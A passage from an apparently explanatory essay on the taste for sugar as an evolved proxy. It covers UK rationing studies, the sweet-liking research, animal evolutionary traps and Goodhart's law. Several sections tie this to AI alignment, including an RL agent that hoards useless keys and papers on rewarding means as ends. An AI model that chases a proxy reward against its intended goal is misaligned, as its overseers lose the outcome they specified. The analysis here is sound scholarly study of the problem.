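The end of rationing in 1953 also gave researchers a way to measure harm from sugar. Comparing people who choose to eat a lot of sugar with people who don't is a poor test, because the two groups also differ in income, education and much else. When rationing ended, access to sugar changed on a set date rather than through personal choice. *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life* (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, 2024) uses this change to compare adults conceived just before rationing ended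 with adults conceived just after, using data from UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British volunteers. Both groups spent most of their lives with plentiful sugar, but they differed in how much of their first 1,000 days, from conception to about the age of two, they had spent under rationing.

The sample contained 38,155 people who had lived under rationing during those days and 22,028 who had not. Early rationing reduced the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 35% and of high blood pressure by about 20%. It also delayed diabetes by four years and high blood pressure by two. Rationing during pregnancy alone accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk. The protection grew the longer a child lived under rationing after birth, especially beyond six months, when babies usually start eating solid food.

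Other researchers have since applied the same design to other diseases. Zheng and his co-authors followed 63,433 people and found that those who had been under rationing in the womb and for one to two years afterwards developed cardiovascular disease at about 80% of the rate of people who had never been under rationing (a hazard ratio of 0.80). The ratio was 0.89 for rationing in the womb only and 0.86 with up to a year more, so a longer time under rationing went with a lower risk. For stroke, the ratio for the longest period was 0.69. *Sugar restriction in the first 1000 days after conception*, a study of lung disease, found a ratio of 0.75 for asthma.

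In *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity*, Gracner, Boone and colleagues (2026) combined four measurements, including waist-to-hip ratio and body fat percentage, into an index of body fat. They counted as obese anyone who scored as high as the top tenth of people who were never rationed. Obesity was 3.2 percentage points (about 30%) less common among people who had been under rationing until the age of two. The average score moved by only 0.07 standard deviations, and rationing in the womb alone made no significant difference.

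These are large effects from a modest change in diet, and they depend on a statistical adjustment. In the raw counts from Zheng and colleagues, 8.5% of people who never experienced rationing developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 8.6% of those who experienced it longest. The 20% difference appears only after adjusting for age, because the rationed group was about two years older and heart disease becomes more common with age. The adjustment is necessary, but everyone in the longest-rationed group was born before anyone in the never-rationed group, so an error in separating the effects of age and date of birth could look like an effect of sugar.

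Zheng and colleagues checked for a general trend across birth years in several ways. Time under rationing had no consistent effect on cataracts or osteoarthritis, which also become more common with age but have no known link to sugar in infancy. Americans born before and after the same dates did not differ in heart problems, and neither did UK Biobank participants born abroad. A general trend would probably have shown up in at least one of these comparisons.

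It is harder to tell whether sugar or something else about the end of rationing was responsible. The researchers know when people were born, but not what they ate as babies. Amanda Adler, a professor of diabetic medicine, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on sugar rationing in utero and early life* that nobody knows whether the children who later avoided diabetes were the ones who had eaten less sugar.

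*Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment* (Cirillo, 2026) challenges a study that linked early rationing to lower rates of cancer. The government had relaxed the ration in stages, so households were already buying about 63 grams of sugar per person per day before the September cutoff, up from 41 at the start of the year. Babies also received sugar under rationing. Their green ration books included an allowance of sugar and sweets, at first intended for the mother, and the official instructions for dried baby milk specified one and a half teaspoons of sugar per feed. Purchases of fats rose by 12.6% around the cutoff, so sugar was not the only food that changed.

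In *Reply to Cirillo*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) defended their cancer study by moving the cutoff for the end of rationing from September 1953 to March or June, which changed the hazard ratios by at most 0.02. They also found that Cirillo had added figures in grams to figures in tens of grams. With the units corrected, the 8.8% rise he reported in fruit and vegetables became a 3.3% fall, though the rise in fats remained. But they conceded that they had described babies' diets too strongly, and that their results measure the effect of living under rationing rather than the effect of a known dose of sugar. That is a sensible reading of all these studies. Sugar intake changed more than any other part of the diet when rationing ended, so sugar is the most likely cause, but the studies can't rule out a contribution from fats or from calories in general.

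The brief free market in sweets in 1949 produced a different result. Van den Berg and his co-authors studied about 84,000 people and compared those who were in the womb during any part of it with those who were in the womb just before or after. More sweets during pregnancy was associated with a slightly lower body mass index in later life, by 0.09 units or about a quarter of a kilogram, and with slightly lower sugar intake. They found no significant effect on diabetes or heart disease.

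The explanation offered for the 1949 results is also a mismatch theory, but within a single lifetime. A fetus may develop to suit the conditions it meets in the womb, so exposure to sugar before birth would prepare it better for a diet high in sugar. If that were the main effect, children of the rationing years should have coped badly when sugar became plentiful, but the 1953 studies found that they were healthier. The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because the 1949 episode involved only sweets, lasted a few months and ended with a return to rationing. Still, the 1949 results cast some doubt on the part of the 1953 effect that researchers attribute to pregnancy.

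Even if sugar entirely explains the 1953 results, they only show the effects of sugar in the first two years of life, whereas the usual story is about a lifetime of eating too much. A fetus can't choose its diet, and parents decide most of what a baby eats, so in these studies the parents' taste for sugar may have harmed their children's health.

### Disease from sugary drinks

The broadest estimate of harm to adults comes from Lara-Castor and colleagues, who modeled how many cases of disease in 184 countries were due to sugary drinks. They combined dietary surveys of 2.9 million people in 118 countries with disease rates and earlier estimates of how much each sugary drink raises the risk of disease, both directly and through weight gain. They estimated that in 2020 the drinks caused 2.2 million new cases of type 2 diabetes (9.8% of the total) and 1.2 million new cases of cardiovascular disease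 (3.1%), as well as about 80,000 deaths from diabetes and 258,000 from cardiovascular disease. In Colombia, they attributed nearly half of new diabetes cases to sugary drinks.

The result depends on the accuracy of the model's risk figures. These come mostly from studies that followed people who chose their own drinks, with some support from randomised trials, and the researchers state that their estimates do not prove cause and effect. Unlike the rationing studies, though, the model concerns people who chose what they drank, as the usual story requires.

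The form of the sugar also seems to matter. People swallow and digest a sugary drink quickly, and it leaves them less full than solid food with the same calories. High doses of rapidly digested fructose cause the liver to make fat. Foragers eating fruit got sugar more slowly and with fibre, although honey is a counterexample, and the Hadza eat thousands of kilocalories of it in a day when they can. Some of the harm may therefore come from the body's weak sense of fullness after a drink, rather than from liking sweetness too much.

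### Does a sweet tooth make people fat?

If a taste for sweetness drives people to overeat, we might expect the people who like it most to be the fattest. Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comparing body composition between the sweet-liking phenotypes*, using individual data from 15 studies and 2,368 people. They sorted participants by how much they liked a strong sugar solution, usually with several times as much sugar as a soft drink. Extreme sweet-likers enjoyed it, sweet-dislikers found it unpleasant, and moderate sweet-likers were in between.

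The groups did not differ significantly in body fat percentage or waist size. Extreme sweet-likers had a slightly higher body mass index than moderate ones, by 0.7 units, probably because they carried more lean tissue. They had about 2 kilograms more lean tissue than sweet-dislikers of the same sex. In one of the team's own experiments, with 200 young adults, the sweet-dislikers had the highest body fat percentage, by almost 4 percentage points, but a second experiment did not clearly repeat this.

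Lean tissue uses a lot of energy, so people with more of it need more food. The finding fits the possibility that liking for sweetness still follows the body's needs to some extent, as it must if the taste still serves its original purpose. The finding could also be due to who happened to take part, since the team obtained data from only 13 of the 53 eligible published studies, and only three of the 15 datasets measured lean tissue.

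These results weaken the case that liking sugar leads to overeating, but they don't rule it out. They compare people with one another, and a taste that nearly everyone shares could raise everyone's intake without explaining why some people are fatter than others. If even a mild liking is enough to make people accept the sugar that manufacturers put in bread, sauces and drinks, then all three groups would eat too much when sugar became cheap, and how much they enjoyed a laboratory solution would hardly matter. The twin study in the previous section found that liking of this kind was only weakly correlated with what people ate. In the meta-analysis, waist size also rose faster with age among extreme sweet-likers than in the other groups, which is one sign of a slower effect.

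People who tell the sugar story often add that eating sweet food strengthens the taste for it. If so, cheap sugar would strengthen an old drive as well as satisfy it. The World Health Organization has advised people to reduce the sweetness of their whole diet, whatever its source, and such advice is based on the idea that less exposure leads to less liking. Čad, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Study protocol of the sweet tooth study*, pointed out that there was little evidence for this and designed a randomised trial to test it.

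The trial assigned Dutch adults to one of three diets for six months. Sweet-tasting food supplied 10–15% of the energy in one diet, 25–30% in another and 40–45% in the third. Both sugar and sweeteners provided the sweetness. Čad and colleagues report that the diets had no effect on people's liking for sweetness, their food choices or their weight. All three groups gained about half a kilogram. Several of the reviewers helped to run the trials they describe, and one works for Cargill, a company that sells sweeteners. Still, a null result from a randomised trial is hard to dismiss on those grounds.

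In adults, the drive seems to be stable, since neither six months of very sweet food nor six months with little sweetness changed it. It may be easier to change in infancy. In *Dietary sugar exposure in early life and risk of adult mental health*, another study that uses the 1953 cutoff, people who had spent longest under rationing reported a lower preference for sweet foods as adults.

The trial also separates the effect of sweetness from that of sugar. If a diet can be three times as sweet without making people heavier, the harm usually attributed to sugar comes from what accompanies the taste, such as energy and fast digestion. National trends support this. *Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom* reports that the British diet became less sweet between 2008 and 2019 while body weight generally rose, so the weight gain was not caused by increasing sweetness.

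### Chocolate, microbes and famine

Alcock, Maley and Aktipis (2014), in *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?*, argue that evolutionary mismatch is not sufficient to explain unhealthy eating. Their main example is chocolate, one of the foods that people crave most, which human ancestors never ate and which meets no nutritional need. This objection does not count against a theory of proxies. If selection built in a liking for certain cues rather than for particular foods, a food that combines sugar with fat should be very attractive even if it is new.

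The three researchers also observe that cravings occur in times of plenty and that fasting reduces them. This is hard to explain if cravings evolved to get a hungry animal to eat, since such a drive might be expected to grow stronger with hunger. They suggest that gut microbes influence what people want, because a microbe that lives on a certain nutrient benefits when its host eats more of it. Part of a craving would then serve the microbe's reproduction rather than the person's. Most of their evidence comes from mice, and in one experiment they cite, mice raised without any gut microbes preferred sweets *more* than ordinary mice did, which suggests that microbes are not the source of a sweet tooth. Microbes are best treated as a possible influence alongside the evolved taste, affecting whether people who like sweets overeat them.

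The biologist John Speakman disputed another part of the mismatch account, its explanation of why people get fat. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that repeated famines had favoured "thrifty" genes, which help people store energy when food is plentiful, and that these genes cause diabetes now that the famines no longer come. In *Thrifty Genes for Obesity, an Attractive but Flawed Idea* (2008), Speakman argued that the idea fails whether famines are ancient or recent. If famines have killed people throughout human history, selection has had time to spread thrifty genes to everyone, and everyone in a rich country should be fat, yet many people there are lean. If severe famines began only with farming, there have been too few of them for selection to spread such genes widely.

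Speakman added that famine mostly kills small children and the old, often through infection, and that a little extra fat may not have saved many of them. Foragers also do not grow fat in the good years between famines, as people with thrifty genes should. His explanation is that predators once kept human ancestors lean, because fat animals are easier to catch. Once people had weapons, fire and large groups, being fat was less dangerous, and the genes that set an upper limit on body fat drifted at random. That would explain why people differ so much in how easily they gain weight. In the same year, the nutrition researcher Andrew Prentice and two colleagues argued that famine still played a role because it sharply reduces fertility, so women with more stored energy could have had more children even if the women themselves were no more likely to survive.

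Speakman's argument concerns what the body does with surplus food, and so how eating more leads to illness, not why people like sweetness. If he is right, selection favoured a taste for sugar but not getting fat, and the harm comes partly from a trait that selection had stopped controlling. The account of sugar doesn't depend on famine, because an irregular supply of food, such as the Hadza's honey, is enough to make eating a surplus worthwhile.

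### Disease is not the same as fewer children

Nearly all of this evidence concerns health, but natural selection depends on how many descendants people leave. A disease that strikes at seventy can ruin someone's old age without much effect on how many children they had. Lara-Castor and colleagues' estimates by age show roughly how much of the damage comes early enough to affect reproduction. Each year, sugary drinks cause about 26 new cases of cardiovascular disease per million people aged 20 to 24, compared with 585 per million among those aged 80 to 84. New diabetes cases due to the drinks are most common between 45 and 49, when few women can still have children.

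Some of the harm does come earlier. In the model, sugary drinks account for about 300 new cases of diabetes per million people aged 25 to 29 each year, and diabetes can complicate pregnancy. Parents who fall ill in their fifties may also be less able to help with grandchildren. These effects could slightly reduce the number of descendants. But the rationing studies measured diseases, weight and schooling, not how many children people had, so they cannot show whether those who ate more sugar had fewer.

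The usual account of sugar switches from one goal to another, using reproduction to explain why people like sugar and health to explain why liking it is now a problem. Judged by reproduction alone, the taste has lost most of its use, because in a country where almost nobody is short of calories, an extra spoonful of sugar no longer helps anyone raise children. Whether the taste now *reduces* reproduction is an open question. Contraception is a much clearer case, since it lets people satisfy an evolved desire for sex without reproducing.

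The claim about health is better supported, and it is the one most people have in mind. Natural selection favoured reproduction rather than health itself, but for most of the past, eating enough to stay healthy and eating enough to reproduce required much the same behaviour, so the taste for sugar served both. The taste now works against health, which people want for themselves, so they try to correct it.

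### Correcting a taste from the inside

Dieting relies on restraint and leaves the taste and supply of sugar unchanged. In one trial that Čad and colleagues review, people lost weight on a strict two-month diet and then tried to keep it off. Those who avoided sweeteners were 7.5 kilograms below their starting weight at six months and 5.6 kilograms below it at twelve. This was an improvement, but they were already regaining weight.

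The other half of the participants replaced sugar with sweeteners, which satisfy the taste for sugar without supplying its energy. They regained weight at about the same pace but from a lower point, and at twelve months they had kept off 1.6 kilograms more than the group that avoided sweeteners. They had also cut their sugar intake by about twice as much. But the two groups did not differ significantly in body fat, and the World Health Organization advises against using sweeteners to control weight.

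Taxes change people's surroundings rather than relying on their willpower. In 2018 Britain introduced a levy on soft drinks that rises with their sugar content, and many manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid it. *Changes in Soft Drinks Purchased by British Households* (Pell et al., 2021) compared purchases a year later with the trend before the government announced the levy. Households were buying about 10% less sugar in soft drinks, or 30 grams a week, but the same volume of drinks. Many shoppers may not have noticed the change.

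Appetite drugs act directly on the drive to eat. Semaglutide imitates a gut hormone that makes people feel full, and it reduces appetite in general, not only for sugar. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding et al., 2021) found that people who took the drug for 68 weeks lost 14.9% of their body weight on average, compared with 2.4% for people on a placebo. Both groups also received advice on diet and exercise. In a follow-up, participants who stopped taking the drug regained about two thirds of the lost weight within a year, because it had suppressed their appetite only while they were taking it.

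People can see that one of their own drives is a poor guide and act on that knowledge. Understanding this about their taste for sugar did not weaken it, but it let them plan around it by restraining themselves, satisfying it in less harmful ways, changing what shops sell or dulling their appetite with a drug. The key-collecting agent could not do this, because nothing in its training gave it a way to notice that the keys had become useless.

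They made these corrections because they wanted other things, such as a longer life or a slimmer body. Few people diet in order to have more descendants, although the taste for sugar evolved because it helped their ancestors do so. An agent that recognises its own proxy has a reason to correct it only if the proxy interferes with something else the agent cares about, and the agent may not care about the goal the proxy was selected for. A person who didn't care about their health or appearance could understand why humans evolved to like sweetness and still have no reason to eat less sugar.

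## Ways in which a proxy comes apart from its goal

Too much cake and a can of diet cola both satisfy the taste for sweetness without serving its original goal. The cake supplies the energy that sweetness once indicated, but in harmful amounts, while the diet cola supplies almost none. Smaller portions would solve the problem with the cake but not with the diet cola, which lacks the energy a hungry person needs.

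At least five kinds of change can make a proxy stop serving its goal. The quantity may go beyond the range that selection tested, a cue may lose its connection to what used to produce it, or something scarce may become plentiful. The agent's success may change its surroundings, or a new option may satisfy the proxy better than any earlier one. These changes often occur together, as they did with sugar, but any one can be enough.

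### Beyond the tested range

Suppose that eating x units of sugar in a day gives a forager a benefit of

B(x) = 10x − x²

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The first units do the most good, each further unit adds less, and beyond some point more sugar does harm. The benefit peaks at 25, when the forager eats 5 units. Above 10 units, eating no sugar would have been better.

Now suppose that foragers never find more than 3 units in a day. Within that range another unit always helps, so "eat all you find" is the best possible rule. A more cautious rule, "eat up to 5 units and then stop", does exactly as well:

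| Units of sugar available | Benefit of eating all you find | Benefit of stopping at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 | 25 |
| 12 | −24 | 25 |

Selection can favour one rule over another only if they lead to different results, and they never do when 3 units or fewer are available. If stopping requires an extra mechanism in the body, selection would even favour the greedy rule, because the mechanism uses resources and brings no benefit. At 12 units the greedy rule yields −24, though the forager, the sugar and its effect on the body are the same and only the supply has changed.

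An observer with data from the tested range could make the same mistake. At 3 units, the x² term subtracts only 9 from 30, so it is easy to overlook. Someone who measured the benefit at 0 and 3 units and drew a straight line through the results would predict a benefit of 84 at 12 units. The actual benefit there is −24, because the x² term subtracts 144 from 120.

Foragers sometimes eat huge amounts of sugar in a day, as the Hadza do when they find honey, but they don't have the supply to do so every day of the year. The tested range that matters for humans is therefore probably intake over months rather than at one sitting.

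### Sweetness without sugar

An artificial sweetener can make sweetness a poor guide to benefit at any quantity. Let s be the amount of sweetener a person eats, measured in units as sweet as one unit of sugar. The tongue responds to x + s, but the benefit still depends only on the amount of sugar, x. A hungry forager who chooses 3 units of sweetener over 2 units of sugar tastes more sweetness but gets a benefit of 0 instead of 16. Three units is within the tested range, so a rule about when to stop would not have helped. The forager would need a better cue, such as a sensor for energy.

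The same break between sweetness and calories can help someone who eats too much sugar. A person who would otherwise eat 12 units of sugar, but replaces 9 of them with sweetener, tastes just as much sweetness and gets a benefit of 21 instead of −24. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call this "proxy appropriation" in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so the taste receptor fails badly at finding energy. Consumers buy aspartame because of that failure, since they want the taste without the calories. Real dieters also benefit from sweeteners, but much less than these invented numbers suggest.

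### Changes around the agent

Even a small amount of sugar can do harm once other food is plentiful. Suppose the curve applies to energy from all food, not just sugar. A forager with nothing else to eat gains 21 from 3 units of sugar. Someone who has already had 6 units of energy from other meals has a benefit of 24, and the same 3 units of sugar would reduce it to 9, a loss of 15, because energy is no longer what the person lacks. The agent that hoarded keys in the maze made a similar mistake, since chests had become scarcer than keys.

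The brain's reward system relies on dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn what is worth pursuing. Sacco (2024) argues in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* that this whole system evolved where resources were limited and depends on that limit, so companies can now sell products that people keep pursuing at the expense of their health. Sacco does not test this explanation.

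Scarcity can end without any action by the agent, for example when the weather improves. In other cases, pursuing the proxy changes the surroundings. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared plague, began to pay for dead rats, and later paid one cent for each rat's tail. According to John and colleagues, residents handed in thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats without tails in the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged. A pile of tails would have been a fair sign of dead rats before the bounty, but the bounty made it a bad one.

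A new option can make a proxy fail even if all the old options remain as good as they were. Suppose that sweet fruit is nutritious except for one rare kind that is pure sugar. The rare fruit hardly affects the correlation between sweetness and nutrition, and a forager who eats the first sweet fruit within reach will nearly always eat well. A forager who can search the whole forest for the sweetest fruit will find the rare kind and eat nothing else. The rare fruit was in the forest all along, but it became an option for the forager only through better searching.

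### Four Goodhart effects

Such failures are best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them more formally. Readers of Garrabrant's original post illustrated all four with a basketball team that picks its players by height.

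In a *regressional* effect, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score selects for the goal and for luck. If sweetness reflects nutrition and noise in equal measure, a fruit that is 2 units sweeter than average is only 1 unit more nutritious on average. The tallest basketball players are good but rarely the best. Choosing the highest score is still the right policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the form that seems easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount the score accordingly.

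This reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. If the distribution of gaps has a long tail, so that huge gaps are not especially rare, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal.

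In an *extremal* effect, very high scores lie outside the range where anyone observed the correlation. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these effects into two groups. In the first, a single relationship holds throughout, but a simple rule describes it well only in the observed range. The sugar curve is an example, since its x² term was too small to notice in that range. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some boundary. Wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so even a perfect rule for low altitudes would fail higher up.

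In a *causal* effect, the agent raises the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal. For example, high-heeled shoes make basketball players taller but worse at basketball. Similarly, adding sweetener to food produces the sweet taste without the energy that used to cause it. The problem does not arise for someone who only chooses among things as they find them, such as a forager picking the sweetest wild berry.

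An *adversarial* effect requires someone else whose aims conflict with the goal. A college player who knows that scouts want height may exaggerate his own. If people choose food by its sweetness, a confectioner can profit by making food that is sweeter and less nutritious. This can happen without any wish to harm, as long as sales depend on taste and not on the customer's health.

The taste for sugar can therefore fail in all four ways, depending on the food. Eating too much honey is an extremal failure, and living on diet cola would be a causal one. Eating a snack that a company designed to be hard to resist is an adversarial failure. The regressional failure is always present, because the sweetest food was never quite the most nourishing.

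### The dispute over sugar

Garrabrant used sugar as an example of an extremal effect, but one reader thought the example was wrong. The reader argued that the taste for sugar tracked calories, which people needed, and that human ancestors would have benefited from eating Twinkies, an American packaged cake, if they had found them. On this view, people have an open-ended liking for something that eventually does them more harm than good, but its sweetness is not a false signal of calories. The reader suggested bright fruit as a better example, because colour used to indicate vitamins and modern growers can breed for colour alone.

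Garrabrant replied that the example works *because* ancestors would have benefited. The taste for sugar developed where sugar was scarce. People then became much better at obtaining it, and the proxy stopped working at the new levels. The reader answered that the term "Goodhart effect" should not cover going beyond the range of the data, only cases where the signal or the value stays in the familiar range but the two no longer match, as with sweeteners. Garrabrant agreed that a difference between training conditions and later conditions is not enough. He counts it as a Goodhart effect if the conditions differ because someone's pursuit of the proxy has made it unusually high.

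The two agree about what sugar does, but Garrabrant's condition affects what to expect from more capable agents. If good summers fill a forest with honey, a clever forager is in no more danger than a dull one, but if honey becomes plentiful because foragers have learned to keep bees, the danger grows with their skill. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they consider them especially important for AI.

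Sugar meets Garrabrant's condition for humanity as a whole, but not for each person who eats it. People who wanted sweetness, or wanted to sell it, made sugar abundant over several centuries. A child born today played no part in that, so for that child cheap sugar is an ordinary distribution shift.

The reader's distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. A limit on quantity solves the problem of the 12 units of sugar, but it doesn't help a hungry person with a bag of sweetener, who needs a different cue. John and colleagues discuss the same four categories in an appendix and treat regressional and extremal effects as errors of inference, in which someone draws a wrong conclusion from a correlation. They add that once an agent acts on that conclusion, the error affects the world like any other intervention.

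### Traps for other animals

Biologists have found many animals in the same position as people with cheap sugar. In an evolutionary trap, an animal follows a cue that used to be reliable and chooses an option that is worse for its survival or reproduction than an available alternative. If the choice is about where to live or breed, biologists call it an ecological trap. *Evolution of the polycrisis* lists human overconsumption of sugar as an evolutionary trap, alongside seabirds that cannot tell plastic from plankton. It adds that researchers who study people usually speak of "mismatch" instead, which has limited contact between the two fields.

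A trap forms only when an animal relies on an indirect cue and conditions change faster than its response can adapt. The change can make a bad option more attractive or make an attractive option worse. Indigo buntings, small North American songbirds, like to nest where forest meets open ground. People have created many abrupt forest edges, which attract the birds but also concentrate the predators that raid their nests. The birds now prefer the places where their nests are least likely to succeed.

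*Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* separates severe traps, which animals prefer to good habitat, from traps they find only as attractive as good habitat. It argues that animals are more likely to choose a trap when they know little about their surroundings, are in poor condition or are short of time. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains that migratory birds are often short of time when they choose a breeding site, so they use signs such as the vegetation to predict how good the site will be weeks later.

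Mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, but dry asphalt reflects it too, often more strongly than a stream does. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes observations from the summers of 2012 and 2013 at a bridge over the Danube. The bridge interrupted the reflection from the river, and massive numbers of females flying upstream to lay their eggs laid them on the road instead. The study also cites an earlier count of 1.5 million mayflies in one night on an illuminated road, where they formed a dense layer about a centimetre thick. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, eggs that aquatic insects lay on such surfaces die. These counts don't show what share of the mayfly population is lost this way.

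Gwynne and Rentz reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) that males of an Australian jewel beetle were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like a female, with small bumps that resembled those on her wing covers. When the researchers put four bottles on open ground, beetles flew to two of them within half an hour and stayed until the researchers removed them. The bottles were a new option that satisfied the males' proxy for a female extremely well, and real females were still available nearby.

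A trap can also arise while the options stay the same. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites in a laboratory for ten generations by their choice of host plant. The mites initially preferred cucumber to tomato, and selection did not change this preference. By the end, the preference had become harmful. Mortier and Bonte attribute this to the mites' own adaptation, which changed how well the mites did on the same plants.

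### How animals get out

An animal population can escape a trap through learning or natural selection. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that selection is often too slow to keep pace with the changes people cause, which makes learning important. But learning can't help an animal that gets only one chance in its life, such as a mayfly that lays its eggs on a road.

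Northern quolls, small Australian predators, face this kind of trap when they attack cane toads, which look like food but are poisonous enough to kill them. In a 2010 study, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine gave captive quolls a small dead toad containing a chemical that made them feel sick, so they could learn from the mistake without dying. After release, these quolls survived longer than untrained ones.

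German cockroaches prefer sweet food. *Enormous expansion of the chemosensory gene repertoire in the omnivorous German cockroach* recounts how pest controllers exploited this by putting sugars such as glucose into poisoned bait. Populations in America, Europe and Asia then escaped the bait by evolving an aversion to glucose, apparently independently. A single gene is responsible for the aversion. In these cockroaches, glucose activates the nerve cells that respond to bitterness, and they will refuse it even after two days without food.

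The aversion puts cockroaches at a disadvantage when there is no poison. *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes* (Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues, 2017) describes 48 caged populations kept without poison on four diets. Each population started with ten cockroaches that accepted glucose and ten that rejected it. One copy of the gene variant is enough to make a cockroach reject glucose, so if both types did equally well, about a quarter of later generations should accept it. Where all the food contained glucose, the share that accepted it was already higher than a quarter after six months. After twelve months it was higher on every diet, including those without added glucose.

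Mating may be part of the reason. Male cockroaches attract females with a sugary secretion, but *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests* reports that this secretion repels females with the aversion. Males in affected populations have since evolved a different blend of sugars.

Selection replaced the cockroaches' liking for glucose with a dislike of it, rather than giving them a concept of poison. The dislike is another proxy. It works well where pest controllers use glucose bait, but elsewhere it makes cockroaches refuse harmless food. Young ones that had only food with glucose grew more slowly and were less likely to survive.

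### Proxy failure in general

John and colleagues argue that rat bounties, school exams, animal signals and addiction all follow one pattern, which they call proxy failure. In their terms, a *regulator* has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the agents were the residents and the proxy was the number of rat tails. For diet, the regulator is a system in the brain that ranks possible actions, and the agents are the brain's representations of different foods, which compete for priority. The goal is nutrition and the proxy is the reward from sweetness. Representations that bring more reward become stronger, without any intent to cheat.

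In this theory, a proxy is under pressure to diverge from its goal when two conditions hold. Feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well. Agents who search for more of the proxy will then sooner or later find the easiest way to get it. Easy ways often do not serve the goal. For example, cutting off a rat's tail was easier than reducing the number of rats.

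Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail, because the people or systems that use the proxy may be under selection too. A company that rewards its sales staff for making many short, useless phone calls will lose money until it changes the target or goes bankrupt. Animals whose tastes lead them to seriously harmful diets leave fewer descendants. Selection against a taste for sugar is probably weak, since most of the resulting disease comes after people have had their children.

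The account describes many cases persuasively, but it is not yet a tested theory. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested whether more complexity makes failure more likely, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the whole pattern would look like. The theory also allows for so many constraints that it could fit almost any outcome unless someone specifies in advance how strong those constraints are.

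In a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues, the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that natural selection works over generations, so within one lifetime people can only choose by what they find rewarding. The brain makes harmful and good choices by the same process, so the process alone does not show that a proxy has failed. Ainslie proposes looking at how preferences change over time. An addictive proxy produces a temporary preference, while a person's real goals outlast it. By this test, someone who plans to skip dessert, eats it and regrets it has a failing proxy, but someone who always wants dessert and never regrets it does not, even if it shortens their life.

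Ainslie's test explains why people fight some of their evolved desires and happily keep others, such as sex with contraception. The test would miss someone who never regrets eating sugar because they do not know what it does to them. But his argument shows that a claim of proxy failure is incomplete without a stated goal, and John and colleagues accept that this applies to their own examples.

Another commentary, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), argues that a varied and changing set of proxies limits the damage when one of them fails. The brain has separate circuits for eating, drinking and mating, and each drive is a different proxy for evolutionary success. Together, the drives track evolutionary success better than any single drive would if the animal pursued it to the limit. On this view, addiction occurs when the system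 gets stuck on one goal. The research on ecological traps supports a similar idea, because an animal that checks several cues goes wrong only if they all mislead it.

Having several proxies protects a goal only if they fail separately. Hunger, fullness and the taste for sweetness once kept one another in balance, and fullness still stops most people from eating a whole cake. A sugary drink provides sweetness and energy but leaves people less full than solid food would, so fullness does less to limit how much sugar they consume.

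## How much harm follows when a means is rewarded as an end

Rewarding a means can be harmless, or even useful. The simulated agents that had to drink before they could eat did best with a reward that penalised thirst, although thirst did not directly affect their fitness. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues show that adding even a small reward for a means to the reward for the end can lead to the worst outcome an environment allows. The same small reward can also do no harm, depending on how often the agent can reach the end.

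The paper considers a misspecified reward, but its calculation depends only on what the agent pursues, so it applies equally to an agent that came to want the means through evolution or through training on a correct reward.

### Reward and value

The reward of a state is how good it is to be in that state, leaving aside what comes next. Its value also counts everything the state leads to. An hour in a dentist's chair has a negative reward, but its value can be high because years without toothache follow. Marklund and colleagues calculate value by assuming that the agent acts as well as possible from that state onwards, subtracting the long-run average reward from the reward at each step, and adding up the results.

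People who want an end steer towards states with high value, including unpleasant ones. An observer, or a designer writing a reward for a machine, can easily mistake that value for reward. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. With r for the true reward, V for value and r̂ for the proxy reward, the proxy conflates the two if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value. The constants c (which must be positive) and k are there because multiplying every reward by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to which behaviour scores best.

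### Three states and one proxy

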